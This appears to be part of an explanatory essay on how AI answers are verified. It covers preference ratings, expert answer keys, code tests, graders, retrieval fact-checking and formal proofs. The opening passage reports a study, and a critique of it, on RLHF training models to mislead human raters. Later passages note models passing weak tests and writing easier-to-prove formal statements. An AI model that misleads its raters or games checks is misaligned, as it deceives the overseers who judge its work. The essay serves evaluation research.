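A more serious worry is that training on human approval teaches a model to fool the people who rate it. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which reported that people's error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model's RLHF training. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code. Their findings, published in ICLR Blogposts as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how much the study shows.

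In the study's other task, the model answered questions about a story. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll switched to a newer model and gave the full story to both it and the reward model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

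### When the experts are wrong

An expert who works out the answer gives a far better signal than a rater who states a preference, but experts also make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from the specialists who contributed them. The researchers adapted the problems to have numerical answers so that they could avoid using a model as the judge, which they considered an extra source of error.

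An agent running GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several problems. When the specialists rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the agent's answer was correct in each of those cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. However, a review that starts from disagreements can miss errors in the answer key, because if the expert and the model make the same mistake, the model's answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to recheck it.

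Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger audit of six physics benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors and traced 194 to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One faulty question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying a convention, and two common conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four.

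For four of the benchmarks, the audit covered only questions that a model had failed on every attempt, so these figures don't show what share of all questions is faulty. On CMT-Benchmark, the physicists reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and discarded one.

Errors in an answer key distort results more as models improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 5% of questions. If a model answers 30% of them incorrectly, about one in ten of its apparent failures is a correct answer that the key marks wrong. If the model answers only 1% incorrectly, the share rises to about five in six. Both figures assume that the model never matches a wrong key. At that point, a disagreement between the model and the key is stronger evidence against the key, and a verifier trained on the key learns to reject correct work.

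### Tests that reject working programs

A developer can check code by running it instead of asking an expert. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems, gives a model a description of a bug in real software and then runs hidden tests on the model's repair. Three experts had reviewed each problem before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was seriously flawed.

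In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair failed if it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Some passes were also misleading, because every model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of certain problems or solutions from its training data.

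OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. Some of the tests are too weak, rather than too strict, and let incomplete repairs pass. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so by that estimate at least a tenth of all the tasks must be both broken and passed. Some of those passes may be correct repairs that happened to satisfy an unreasonable test, but others may be incomplete.

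A test that rejects a working repair labels a true statement, that the repair works, as "false". This kind of error breaks the simple detector for labelled statements. Weak tests make the opposite error by accepting repairs that don't work, which matters more when a company uses the tests to train a model than when it uses them to find faults.

### Graders with and without a reference answer

Some automatic graders compare an answer with a supplied reference, while others have to decide without one whether the answer is right, which is much harder. According to Karbasi and colleagues, Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were poor at detecting errors in other models' responses. Those models are now old, so the finding is weak evidence of what current models can do.

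Graders can make mistakes even when they have a reference answer to compare against. On one question about the tension in a rope, a model answered P/(3√6) and the reference was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the benchmark's grader measured how much the written formulas differed and gave no credit. Ansari and colleagues audited two benchmarks that used fixed rules of this kind and found that 88 of 130 apparent failures were correct answers. On two others, whose graders include a language model, 7 of 120 were correct. A language model is clearly better at recognising equivalent formulas, but the audit looked only at rejected answers, so it doesn't show how often either kind of grader accepts a wrong one.

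Differences in grading can greatly change a model's score. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, reported that GPT-5.6-Sol solved 32.3% of the 70 challenges in the CritPt benchmark. Ansari and colleagues gave the model 56 of these challenges with their original wording and measured a score of 82.6%. Even if the model had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on all 70, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the gap. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of it to differences in evaluation. They had no access to the official solutions, so their own experts derived new ones, and the 82.6% figure depends on those being correct.

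Graders often disagree when they have no reference answer. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) used four evaluators, including the model Qwen, to judge attempts at unsolved problems in mathematics and physics. At least one evaluator judged 18 of the problems solved, but all four agreed on a successful submission for only ten of them. There was no answer key to settle the rest. Even when graders all agree, they can be making the same mistake.

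### Looking claims up

A retrieval-based fact-checker replaces the answer key with documents that it finds for itself. It usually works in three steps:

1. It splits an answer into claims that can stand alone. "Yuri Gagarin landed on the Moon in 1969, the first person to do so" becomes one claim about who was first and another about the year.
2. It searches for documents that bear on each claim.
3. It compares each claim with the documents and decides whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open.

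The search can supply negative examples without anyone writing them. A document that names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon contradicts the claim about Gagarin, because only one person can be first. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) distinguishes such conflicts from fabrications that no evidence supports or contradicts, such as a report of unicorns in Atlantis around 10,000 BC. The checker typically finds nothing about a fabrication. This leads to the same problem as in the ferry example, where a sailing may be missing from the documents because it never happened or because nobody wrote it down. A checker that rejects every unsupported claim catches fabrications but also rejects many obscure truths.

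The third step can establish only that a claim agrees with a source, which Brunello calls faithfulness. Factuality, or agreement with the world, also requires the source to be right and up to date. An early news report may contain an error that a later one corrects. The checker can also miss errors if it compares wording too loosely. In one of Brunello's examples, a document gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and a model answers "1,083 metres". The number appears in the source, but as a measurement in feet, so the model's answer is more than three times the correct height.

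True sources can mislead as well. Chandra and colleagues ran their physics agents with and without web search. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems with web search and 92% without, while Opus 5.5 solved 92% either way. GLM 5.3 solved only 42% with web search, compared with 52% without, largely because an early sign error spread through a set of linked problems. Each agent had only one run per condition, so these differences are weak evidence. Some individual mistakes are more informative. Two agents found the right paper but copied formulas for five dimensions into a four-dimensional problem. Opus 5.5 used starting data from a paper instead of the data specified in the question, a mistake it did not make without web search. These agents were solving problems, but a fact-checker could similarly compare a claim with a true statement about a different case.

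Without sources, a checker has to rely on signals from the model itself, for which Yona and colleagues collect several AUC figures. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. The best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Searching helps most with obscure facts like those in the biographies, about which a model has little information. But a model that decides when to search must first detect its own uncertainty, and Yona and colleagues point out that current search agents often search when they don't need to. A separate fact-checker can avoid that decision by looking up every claim, but this costs more.

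Even an accurate checker is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long answer. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, one of them false, and the checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average it raises 0.9 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. If the mistakes are independent, a biography with 20 true claims would pass without an alarm only 36% of the time.

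### Proofs that a program can check

A proof checker avoids most of these problems by accepting only formal proofs as evidence. The author writes the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

The first n odd numbers always add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². Testing every case would never finish, but a proof by induction needs only two parts. The first shows that the claim holds for n = 1. The second shows that if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². Once the checker has confirmed both parts, the claim is proved for every n. This short calculation covers infinitely many cases because each follows from the one before. No finite run of true examples could do this for the ferry, since a sailing on day 3 implies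 nothing about day 4.

A proof checker's soundness comes from its rules rather than from training on examples. Each rule leads only from true statements to true statements, so there is no tolerated error rate, and it doesn't matter where the proofs come from. Repeated attempts can get a false statement past a learned verifier, but a proof checker can reject millions of faulty proofs without accepting one, provided that the axioms are sound and the program has no bugs. Lean keeps the part that does the final checking small so that people can inspect it and write independent versions.

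Proof checkers sacrifice completeness. They reject any true statement that comes without a proof, and Gödel showed that some truths of arithmetic have no proof in any given system. But a model can find proofs without anyone having to trust it. In 2026, Axiom Math produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and Anthropic produced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Chandra and colleagues cite AI solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and to a long-standing conjecture about percolation, both with formal proofs.

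Formal proof can also reveal errors in published research. According to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, Joseph Tooby-Smith found an error in the original literature while formalising a result about the stability of a particle physics model with two Higgs doublets.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker verifies the statement that someone wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes the requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The checker can't detect the omission, because the proof about the faulty program is valid.

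Formal languages have conventions that make such slips easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore look the same in Lean but mean something different.

With large theorems, the problem lies in the definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. If someone defined one of the families so loosely that every group belonged to it, the theorem would become trivial and the checker would accept a proof of a few lines. Readers no longer have to follow thousands of pages of argument, but they still have to check that the definitions are the usual ones. With software, the proved property may not be the one that users need. For example, a library proved never to crash with a memory error may still compute the wrong answer.

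Some SWE-bench tests were too strict and others too lenient, even after experts had reviewed them. A formal requirement can have the same faults, and a proof then guarantees the wrong behaviour on every possible input. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, it may also produce a statement that is easier to prove than the intended one.

People can test a formal statement before they rely on it. The programmer could try the sorting requirement on the list 3, 1, 2 and find that it permits an empty output. Mathematicians can test a theorem's statement by proving simple consequences that ought to hold, or by checking that familiar examples fit the definitions. Such tests catch many mistakes but can't prove that the statement is the intended one, because the intention exists only informally. A person still has to judge that, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

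### What each method adds

The table compares these methods with debate. The third column shows which limit from the theory each method's signal can overcome, and the last column shows the condition this depends on.

| Method | Signal supplied | Limit it escapes | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference ratings | Which of two answers people prefer | The impossibility of detection from true examples alone (Karbasi and colleagues), but only where raters prefer the truth | Raters reward accuracy over agreement and style |
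| Expert labels | Statements marked true or false | The same impossibility | The labels are right, and they reach the model's errors |
| Tests for code | The result of running the program | The same impossibility, since a failed test marks a faulty program | The tests match the task and cover all of it |
| Grader with a reference answer | A known answer | Mason and Anand's case of one text that is honest in one world and invented in another | The reference is right, and the grader recognises equivalent answers |
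| Retrieval-based fact-checking | Outside documents | Guo and Li's memory limit on a checker that stores its own facts | The documents are true, current and about the same case |
| Debate | An objection to a particular step | The limit on what a judge can decide alone in polynomial time | The opponent finds the error, and the judge can settle the last step |
| Proof checker | A complete formal proof | Balcan and colleagues' sample bounds for learned verifiers | The axioms and the program are sound, and the formal statement says what was meant |
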